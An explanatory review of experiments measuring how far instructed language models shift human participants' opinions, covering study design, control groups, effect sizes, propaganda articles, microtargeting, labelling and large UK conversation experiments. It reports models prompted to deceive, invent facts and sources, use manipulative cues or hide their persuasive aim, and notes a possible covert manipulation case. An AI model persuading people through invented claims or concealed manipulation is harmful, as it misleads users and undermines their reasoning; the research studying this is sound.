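# How persuasive language models are when told to persuade: the experiments with human participants

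## How an experiment on instructed persuasion works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Since 2023, researchers have run a growing number of experiments on instructed persuasion, in which they give a model a position on some question, instruct it to persuade a person of that position, and measure how far the person's view moves. The persuader is the model or human that argues, and the persuadee is the participant whose view the researchers measure. The topics range from government policy and election candidates to conspiracy theories and gifts to charity, but most of the experiments share one basic design.

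### One experiment from start to finish

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a procedure typical of the field with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants first took a short writing test. Those who passed read a consent form, which mentioned that they might talk with an AI model, and gave some basic facts about themselves. A computer then randomly assigned each participant one political issue. Participants answered three questions about their issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

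For the first set of conversations, the researchers picked ten issues on which public support was moderate. Someone who already rates a policy at 98 has almost no room to move up, so a sample full of such people would make any persuader look weak.

The computer then randomly assigned each participant to chat with a model, read a static message (a fixed text of about 200 words that a model had written earlier), or join a control group that received no persuasion. For those who would chat, it also randomly chose the model and the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Every prompt named the stance to argue for. The plainest added little more than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the others prescribed a technique, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence.

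The participant and the model then exchanged messages for two to ten turns. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants earned their fee after two turns. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again, evaluated the conversation, and read a debrief. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between the people who talked with the persuader and the control group.

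Other teams vary this design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had human persuaders waiting online, so their software could assign each persuadee to a human or a model on arrival. They did not tell persuadees which one they had. Some experiments measure an action as well as the rating, such as signing a petition or giving away part of the participant's own bonus.

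### Why the researchers instruct the model

Ordering a model to persuade may seem an odd way to find out whether it is dangerous. The reasoning behind it is easiest to see for deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, point out that a model misleads someone only if it both tries and succeeds:

P(model deceives a person) = P(model acts deceptively) × P(model persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

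Suppose a model tries to deceive people in one conversation out of a hundred and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts. It then deceives someone once in 500 conversations. Researchers who waited for this to happen would need a very large sample to estimate how often attempts succeed. When they instruct the model to deceive, it tries in nearly every conversation, so nearly every conversation provides information about what happens once a model tries.

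Such an experiment measures how well a model can persuade when told to, but not how often it would try if nobody had asked. Nor can one simply multiply the result by an outside estimate of how often models misbehave. The result is an average shift in points, which becomes a chance of success only after someone decides how large a shift counts as success. It also reflects how the model argues under that particular prompt, and a model that misled people without instruction might pick other moments and other people.

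Some researchers study only whether a model attempts to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define a persuasion attempt as any generation of content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. They set success aside for two reasons. An argument that fails with one person may work on another, and a model can easily produce such arguments in bulk. The second reason is ethical, since no review board would let researchers try to talk real participants into joining a terrorist group. A second model instead plays the persuadee, and a third judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt. This method can cover topics that would be unethical to test on people, but it cannot show how much the messages would persuade a real person. It also doesn't show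 how inclined models are to persuade spontaneously, because these models too were acting on a prompt. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model which covertly manipulates its users as part of a longer plan is a different case.

Their evaluator is still useful in human experiments. A model can refuse its instruction, or begin to argue and then drift into a neutral summary, so a small effect might mean either weak arguments or no arguments. Costello and colleagues ran the evaluator on the model's opening replies. In their first experiment, it classified 97% of them as attempts to persuade when the model was told to argue for a conspiracy theory and 98% when it was told to argue against one, so refusals can explain very little of that experiment's results.

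### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The experiments need to distinguish persuasion, manipulation and deception, which overlap in ordinary speech. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its aims, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief.

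Suppose a persuader wants a resident to support a new bypass. Citing traffic counts that the resident can check is rational persuasion. Suggesting that only a heartless neighbour could object is manipulation through guilt. Claiming that the council has already secured the money, while knowing that it has not, is deception. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how those options are arranged, are related but fall outside these three categories.

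Under these definitions, manipulation depends on the method of persuasion, so a persuader can manipulate someone into a true belief or a choice that does them good. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation always does to a person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off for it. They measure the two separately, as propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Efficacy is the change in beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. In their results, more cues were not reliably associated with more change.

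They also call the latter measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because one conversation can contain both honest and manipulative arguments, and a rating from 0 to 100 shows how far the persuadee moved but not which arguments caused it. This limitation applies to the whole field. To learn whether a model deceived anyone, researchers also have to examine the transcript, usually by checking the claims in it.

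In instructed persuasion, the researchers supply the goal, so whether the model persuades "deliberately" depends less on whether it can intend anything, which philosophers and computer scientists dispute. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden aim in both of the conditions in which participants chatted with it, so both are cases of instructed persuasion. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, milder condition, they left these out and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

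### From two averages to an effect

In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people rate their support for a congestion charge and are split into two halves, each with an average rating of 48. One half then chats with a model that argues for the charge, while the other half, the control group, does something else for ten minutes. Afterwards, the average is 57 in the first group and 51 in the control group, so the persuasive effect is 57 − 51 = 6 points.

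Many papers convert the points into a standardised effect, usually written d, or g when the authors apply a small correction for sample size:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If it is 12 points, a 6-point shift gives d = 6/12 = 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If it is 30 points, the same shift gives d = 6/30 = 0.2, conventionally a small effect, because the ratings vary more.

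Costello and colleagues analysed only people whose first rating of a conspiracy theory was between 25 and 75. This excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, which narrowed the spread of ratings. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory, which they report as g = 1.18, a very large effect by the usual convention. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 12. With a standard deviation of 30, the same 13.7-point rise would give an effect size of about 0.46. Points are therefore safer for comparing experiments that use the same 0 to 100 scale, though they still depend on how far participants' ratings could move.

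Some studies also report effects as relative percentages or odds ratios. Relative percentages compare one effect with another, so a prompt that is "50% more persuasive" than its rival may have raised the shift from 2 points to 3 or from 10 to 15. Odds ratios describe outcomes that either happen or don't, such as crossing from one side of 50 to the other. If one person in five crosses over in the control group, the odds are 1 to 4. If one in three crosses over after the chat, the odds are 1 to 2. The odds have doubled, so the odds ratio is 2, but the share of people who crossed rose by 13 percentage points, from 20% to 33%.

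An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of six points could mean that everybody shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted by 60 points and the rest stayed where they were. These would have quite different consequences in an election, and distinguishing them requires the full distribution of changes.

### What a control group removes

In the invented experiment, the people who chatted with the model went from 48 to 57, a rise of 9 points. The estimated effect is 6 points, because the control group rose by 3 without being given any argument for the charge. People who have just answered questions about a topic go on thinking about it, and they may read the scale differently the second time. Those who happened to give an unusually low number at first tend to give a more ordinary one later, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A before-and-after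 change in one group includes all these effects as well as the persuader's. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so these effects are similar in both groups and subtracting the control group's change removes them.

Costello and colleagues had the model argue for a conspiracy theory in one group and against it in another, with no neutral group. The difference between the two groups is a randomised comparison. The separate effect of each direction is less certain because it is estimated from before-and-after changes. Belief rose 13.7 points in the first group and fell 12.1 points in the second. If an upward drift unrelated to the model accounted for only 2 points, the arguments against had the larger effect.

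The effects that the subtraction removes depend on what the control group does. In a no-contact control, participants only answer the questions, without encountering a persuader or a message. Subtracting their results removes the effects of time and of answering the questions repeatedly, but not the effect of spending ten minutes with an attentive chatbot, which might leave people in a more agreeable mood whatever the topic.

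Participants in an active control group also chat with a model, but about a neutral topic. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had control participants talk with ChatGPT about something non-political, so both groups spent time typing to a partner, but only one met an argument on the issue. The difference between the groups then reflects the effect of being argued with, plus any tendency of participants to give the answer they think the researchers want, since a neutral chat gives control participants no hint of that answer.

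A static-information control changes what the experiment measures. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over cards with short arguments that the researchers had selected to favour one side. Such a control removes much of the effect of reading one-sided material and leaves whatever a conversation adds. Suppose a third group in the congestion-charge experiment had read cards like these and finished at 55. The model's effect would be 2 points measured against the cards and 6 points against the original control group, and both figures would be correct. An experiment with a static control can find no difference even though the model persuaded many people, because the cards persuaded just as many. Effects measured against different controls should not be ranked together without a warning.

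### Preregistration, dropouts and confidence intervals

Researchers who collect a dozen outcomes and can analyse each in several ways are likely to find something impressive by luck alone. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan naming the main outcome and the analysis before they collect data. They can still run other analyses, but readers can see which ones came later. For instance, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) preregistered their estimate of how persuasion grows with model size across all models combined, and labelled their separate estimates for two types of model as additions to the plan.

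Attrition is the loss of participants before they finish the experiment. Losses before random assignment, as with the writing test, limit who the result applies to but leave the comparison between conditions fair. The comparison can become biased if people leave after assignment. For example, if people who dislike the model's arguments quit, those who stay to give a final rating are easier to persuade, and the measured effect is too large. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, at rates that differed somewhat between conditions. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view.

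The four 2026 experiments each lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of their participants. In two of them, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds. This method trims the group that kept a larger share of its participants until the proportions match, once by discarding its highest ratings and once by discarding its lowest, which gives a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate. The advantage of AI over human persuaders was above zero even in the pessimistic estimate.

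A 95% confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because of chance differences between the groups. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30, the interval for the invented 6-point effect runs from about 2.3 to 9.7. With 5,000 in each group, it narrows to between 4.8 and 7.2.

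Asking the questions before the conversation as well as after it is a cheaper way to narrow the interval, and this is the main reason for doing so. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that already existed at the start, and adjusting statistically for the first rating removes much of it. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the interval with 500 people per group tightens to between 3.8 and 8.2. The interval does not account for errors of design. It can be very narrow even if an ill-chosen control group has inflated the effect, or if the effect holds only for people who answer surveys for money.

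## Experiments with a single written message

In the first experiments on instructed persuasion, participants read a single message of roughly 150 to 300 words. Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old, and later experiments have extended the work to conversation. The single-message design still has advantages. Everyone who receives a given text reads the same words, so nobody gets a stronger argument by typing more or asking better questions. Researchers can also substitute a human-written message for the model's, which is far easier than finding people to chat live, and they can read every text before a participant sees it.

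### Propaganda articles and policy messages

The earliest of these experiments took place in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by OpenAI's GPT-3 with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each of the six topics, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of the style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all.

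The researchers also reduced each original to a one-sentence thesis, for instance that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each of 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with four of the six theses without reading an article, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses. Without an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with a thesis, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

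The model therefore raised the share of people who agreed by 19.1 percentage points. The topics probably made the effect larger. Few Americans have a settled opinion about who gains from a particular air strike in Syria, so one article may supply most of what a reader knows about it. Several of the theses were false or debatable, which makes this an early case of a model persuading people of doubtful claims. The researchers told respondents afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources.

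Goldstein and colleagues then looked at what a propagandist could gain by helping the model. Two of the 18 articles never made the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly different from the level for the original propaganda. Agreement was 46.4% with better-written prompts, and 52.7% when the researchers also used only the best of three articles on each topic, which was higher than for the originals. The 52.7% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best articles by the agreement they had measured, and the highest of three noisy averages is usually partly due to luck. They also compared the best of several model-written texts with the only human-written one.

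*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on ordinary political arguments, run in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans. The researchers circulated the results in 2023 before publishing them in *Nature Communications*. The first experiment concerned a ban on smoking in public places, and the second a ban on assault weapons. In the third, each participant read about one of four policies: a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration.

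For the smoking ban, the researchers asked GPT-3 fifty times for a message of about 200 words that could persuade a reader, and showed each participant in one group one of the fifty results. Fifty members of the public wrote messages from the same instruction, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. A control group read a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. All participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

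The model-written messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points more than the neutral text, and support for the assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The human-written messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. In the third experiment, which had no human writers, the model's effect was 3.2 points. These effects are small, as the effects of campaign messages written by people usually are.

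The comparison with human writers is imprecise. On the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage ran from −1.6 to 2.1 points, so the model could have been somewhat more or less persuasive than the public. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including these two, and found no significant average difference between models and people.

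Bai and colleagues also showed 300 people five model-written messages each and asked them to choose the most persuasive. Across the two experiments that tested the chosen messages, they outperformed unselected ones by 0.9 points, with an interval that just included zero. Together with the propaganda results, this suggests that a campaign would gain more from testing its texts on readers than from asking people to guess which will work.

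Readers rated the model as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, and thought the humans used more storytelling, even though about 94% of those who read a model's message in the second experiment thought a human had written it. The human writers also used "I" and "me" far more often. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two sets of messages may have persuaded people in partly different ways, but they caution that their statistical analysis cannot establish this.

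### Messages tailored to the reader

A model can write a different text for each reader, so it could adapt its argument to a person's age, religion or party. Campaigns call this microtargeting, and many people expected language models to make it cheap and powerful. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested how persuasive it is with 8,587 people in the United States.

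Participants gave seven demographic facts about themselves, such as occupation and education, and three political ones, such as party. A web application then had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words on the spot. One group received a generic message written without these facts. The largest group received a message based on one to nine of their own attributes. A third group received a message tailored to a wrong profile, to test whether any benefit came from accurate tailoring. The control group answered the questions without reading a message.

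| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points against the control group. On average, correct tailoring did not help, and on China and NATO the generic message was significantly better. The significance test for the averages implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points for the benefit of tailoring, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Adding more attributes did not reliably help either.

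The generic message was about twice as persuasive as one tailored to the wrong profile, so GPT-4 was evidently using the profiles to change what it wrote. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why accurate profiles brought no gain. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody, or GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. It may also have treated all Democrats, for example, as one typical Democrat and written something that felt like a stereotype.

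The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that "simple sociodemographics" were a poor basis for tailoring and that richer psychological traits would work better. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had found an advantage for political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't rule out better tailoring, but say that campaigns can obtain party, age and sex, while personality scores are much harder to get. They also point out that several of the studies cited against them, including the personality study, did not, unlike theirs, directly measure attitude change in a randomised experiment.

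In a later experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial issues in the United States. There is only weak evidence that tailoring a single text to the reader's demographics makes it more persuasive. Whether tailoring to personality helps is a more open question.

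### Anthropic's comparison of model generations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. Earlier studies had tested whether a model could persuade people at all, and Anthropic wanted to know whether newer models were more persuasive than older ones.

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm opinions, such as rules for space exploration and the moderation of online content. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, which made 56 claims. One claim was that governments should regulate emotional AI companions. They assigned three people to each claim and asked them to defend it in about 250 words, with a bonus for the author of the most persuasive text. These writers were free to argue however they liked, but they were not professional persuaders.

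Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Two were compact models, Claude Instant 1.2 and the newer Claude 3 Haiku. The other three were the company's larger models from successive generations: Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model worked under four prompts:

- **Compelling case:** convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- **Expert role:** write as an expert persuader, using appeals to emotion, logic and character.
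- **Logical reasoning:** justify the claim with convincing logic.
- **Deceptive:** make the argument as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

The study had 3,832 participants. Each rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

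Among both compact and larger models, each new generation scored higher than the last. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the models. The human-written arguments scored slightly higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their original rating or moved up one step. One step is a sixth of the scale, or about 17 points out of 100, so the scale can easily miss small changes of opinion.

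The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, worked better than rhetorical or emotional language. Anthropic suggests that readers may not check what they are told, which is plausible, since participants in an online survey have little reason to look up a source. But the prompt allowed the model to make things up without requiring it to, and the ranking doesn't separate the effect of false statements from that of more specific arguments, since a precise statistic may persuade people whether it is real or made up.

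This prompt also complicates the comparison with human writers, because Anthropic averaged each model's score over all four prompts. The score on which Opus matched people therefore includes arguments it wrote with permission to make things up. It also includes arguments from less effective prompts, so Opus may have been more persuasive with its best prompt than it was on average.

Anthropic's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This shows that readers did not simply agree with whatever they had just read. It is much weaker evidence about drift on a new policy question, where people are unsure of their answers. Such drift would inflate the scores of all the models and the human writers, so the size of the shifts is more doubtful than the ranking of the models.

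The upward trend is based on five models from one company, and successive generations differed in much more than size. Soon afterwards, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* and found sharply diminishing returns to model size for short texts.

### Topics, editing and unanswered objections

The choice of topic affects all these numbers. Anthropic avoided polarised questions because a study in which hardly anyone changes their mind can't distinguish a good persuader from a bad one. That is sensible for comparing models, but similar shifts should not be expected on questions that people have argued about for years. Bai and colleagues did test a highly contested question, gun control, and it produced the smallest of their three effects. In the tailoring experiment, the messages on renewable energy barely changed people's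 views, probably because support was already very high.

Researchers also decide which texts readers see. Goldstein and colleagues discarded articles that were too short or too long before the experiment. In other studies, researchers corrected the model's factual errors by hand, which protected participants but gave them more accurate texts than the model had produced. Bai and colleagues did not test misinformation, for ethical reasons. Results based on checked or selected texts show how persuasive a model is when people check or select its texts, as a careful campaign might, but not how persuasive it is when it writes to thousands of people unsupervised.

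A fixed text also cannot answer a reader's questions. Someone who reads an argument for a smoking ban and wonders who would enforce it gets no reply unless the text already covers enforcement. Tailoring the text to a reader's profile does little to help, because knowing that she is a 50-year-old Methodist with a degree does not reveal that she is worried about enforcement. A chatbot can ask her what worries her. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a static message with a conversation in experiments in 2025 and found the conversation more persuasive.

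### Whether it matters that readers know

Most readers in the policy experiments did not know that a model had written the message. Legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed or passed rules that require labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will treat it more critically. Earlier research gave some support to that hope. In one experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But people can change their minds after reading a text even if they rate it as unconvincing.

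Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, directly measured how participants' views changed. They drew four policy proposals from Anthropic's set, including research on geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy in June 2024, using evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers edited the messages only to correct factual errors (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. A third were told that an expert AI model wrote it, a third that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

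Support rose by 9.7 points on average. Every participant read a persuasive message, so some of that rise might have happened without one, but the labels were randomly assigned and can still be compared. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and lowered it by 1.0 point compared with the human label. Neither difference was significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

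Disbelief in the labels cannot explain this, since 92% of those who saw one accepted it. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the change of view by about 3 points compared with the human label. The label described an *expert* AI model, and the word "expert" could have offset some distrust of machines. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) did find that a label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate to a representative sample of 3,861 people, but the label had few other effects.

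The labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues called the text "information" and didn't tell readers that it was meant to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of that omission in conversations between a chatbot and 1,500 UK adults. They ran the study in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's AI Act began to require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

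The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on which earlier research had found opinions relatively easy to shift. Participants saw no disclosure, a prominent AI label, or the same label with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

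Participants who had seen the instructions mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they cannot tell which of the three caused these reactions. They also required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas outside an experiment, someone who learns that a chatbot has been told to persuade them can close the window. The measured reduction does not account for people who would have done so.

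## Experiments with a conversation about politics

Two large projects, both published in December 2025, measured how much a conversation with a model changes people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue about policy issues with adults in the United Kingdom. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both projects, so agreement between the results is not fully independent confirmation.

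### Three experiments on 707 issues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The first compared 13 models of very different sizes and also collected conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers used to train models to persuade. The second tested that training, and the third compared GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people. Those who returned had already read a debrief, which may have made some of them warier of the chatbot.

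After the first set of conversations, on ten issues, the researchers wanted a list that covered most of British politics. They collected 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current debate, too specific to Britain or about individual people. They also picked 15 broad areas, such as healthcare and immigration, and had GPT-4o write 360 stances on them, half leaning liberal and half conservative. The researchers then removed unclear or awkward items by hand, which left 697 stances, or 707 with the original ten.

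Averaged over all the models, prompts and training methods, the persuasive effect was 9.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Among participants who had disagreed with the stance beforehand, it was 15.2 points, but they also had more room to move up the scale. A 15-point shift does not mean that most of them came to agree, since a person who goes from 25 to 40 still disagrees, though less strongly.

The 9.4 points are an average over conditions that the researchers chose, with models ranging from ones small enough to run on a laptop to the most expensive then on sale. A different mix of conditions would have given a different average. Weighting the participants to match the British population by age, sex and education left the main results much the same.

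### Conversation against a single message

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.94 points larger (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). GPT-4.5's message had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation's effect was 3.60 points larger (2.55 to 4.65). Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

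In an earlier, smaller experiment, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. An experiment with a few hundred people per group can easily miss a difference of about three points, so the larger experiments are better evidence on this question.

The 200-word messages had about two thirds of the effect of the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. People who chatted could reply, but they also spent longer on the issue and read more arguments. The experiments therefore show that a conversation persuades more than a 200-word message, but not that the exchange itself makes the difference. Researchers could test this by giving one group the full text of somebody else's conversation to read, so that both groups saw the same arguments but only one could reply.

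### Eight prompts

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. Seven were based on theories of persuasion or combined them, and the eighth told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The last column gives invented examples for a model arguing in favour of a congestion charge.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Possible argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | Anything |
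| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | Traffic counts from cities that already have a charge |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | "What is your journey to work like?" |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | A cyclist's account of a near miss |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people | "Many drivers support this too" |
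| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the person's moral values | To a conservative, the duty to look after an old city |
| Debate | Combine techniques found in transcripts of debates in Parliament | A rebuttal followed by a rhetorical question |
| Mega | Choose freely among all these techniques | Any mixture |

The information prompt had the largest effect, 10.60 points, which was 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The second-best prompt's effect was 1.37 points larger than the basic prompt's. Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than models given the basic prompt, which left them to choose their own techniques.

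The results fit an account of political opinion in which new information moves most people toward the position it supports, whatever they believed before. They fit less well with a well-known rival account, in which people defend their group's position and deflect facts that threaten it. If that were the main process, appeals to identity and values should have persuaded people more than evidence did.

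These experiments do not show that deep canvassing or storytelling fails when people do it. Canvassers who used deep canvassing on American doorsteps have reduced prejudice against transgender people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may see a chatbot as less empathic than a human canvasser. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to draw on when it tells stories. Time may matter too, because a model that uses three of a conversation's seven turns to ask questions has only four left for arguments.

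*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, treats the findings as a challenge to decades of campaigns relying on fear, anger and hope. But campaigns often use emotional messages to get existing supporters to donate, sign or vote, while the British experiments measured whether people came to agree with a policy. A message that persuades few people to agree with a policy can still be good at raising money.

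### Counting the claims

To examine why the information prompt was the most persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. "Traffic in the centre fell by a fifth" is such a claim, while "we all deserve cleaner air" is not. The model found 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87.

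The models made the most claims when told to use information. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts within each set of conversations, using the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts to compare.

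The model's prompt was chosen at random, so the information prompt caused both the additional claims and the additional persuasion. This doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction to supply facts probably changes much else in a conversation. The replies may become longer and better organised, and the model may sound more like an expert and ask fewer questions. If people were persuaded by how expert the model sounded rather than by the facts, prompts that produced more claims would still be more persuasive.

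Several other results strengthen the case that the number of claims explains the persuasion. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared models and training methods instead of prompts, and when they used participants' own ratings of how much they had learned instead of the count. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, predicted claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that their developers had trained for general use. But these comparisons have the same weakness as the one between prompts. A newer model makes more claims than an older one, but it also writes better, and participants may report having learned a lot from an argument because they found it convincing.

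A direct test would randomise the number of claims while holding length, tone and structure fixed. Without one, 0.30 points per claim is best read as a summary of how these prompts differed, not as the effect of adding a claim. A model that made 100 claims would not necessarily move people by 30 points; they might stop reading, for example. In these experiments, the conditions with the most claims also often had the least accurate ones.

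### Personal information

A model in conversation can learn about the persuadee simply by asking. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it does better with information supplied in advance, and they supplied it in three ways:

- In the first experiment, the prompt for some conversations included the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations of which about half came with such information, along with facts such as age, education, party, trust in AI and how important the person considered the issue.
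- In the second and third, a reward model that chose among candidate replies had the same information in a random half of cases.

Overall, the effect was 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), a relative gain of about 5%. No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. The benefit is very probably real, but much smaller than the gain from telling the model to use information.

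Other researchers have given personalisation far more weight. The personality study by Simchon and colleagues is one example. Matz, Teeny and colleagues also found that messages were more persuasive when written to fit psychological profiles, and Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues drew similar conclusions from debates in which GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent. There is more than one way to reconcile these findings with the British ones.

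Perhaps personality matters and demographics do not. The British models had a good deal of information about each participant but no personality scores, so Teeny and Matz's objection to demographic tailoring also applies here. The objection is weaker in this case because the models also received each person's explanation of their opinion, which should be more useful to a persuader than their age.

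The conversation may also have made the personal information redundant. In the comparison condition, a participant who opposed a congestion charge because she worked night shifts could say so in her first message, so knowing this in advance would save the model only one turn. Personal data could help more in written messages, where the reader can't reply, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from demographic tailoring there either.

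The smaller studies may have used a better kind of personalisation, but they probably also overestimated its benefit because they had too few participants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, a study would need about 27,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43 points. If the true benefit is that small, a study with a few hundred people per group will usually miss it, and any significant estimate it does report will, by chance, be several times too large.

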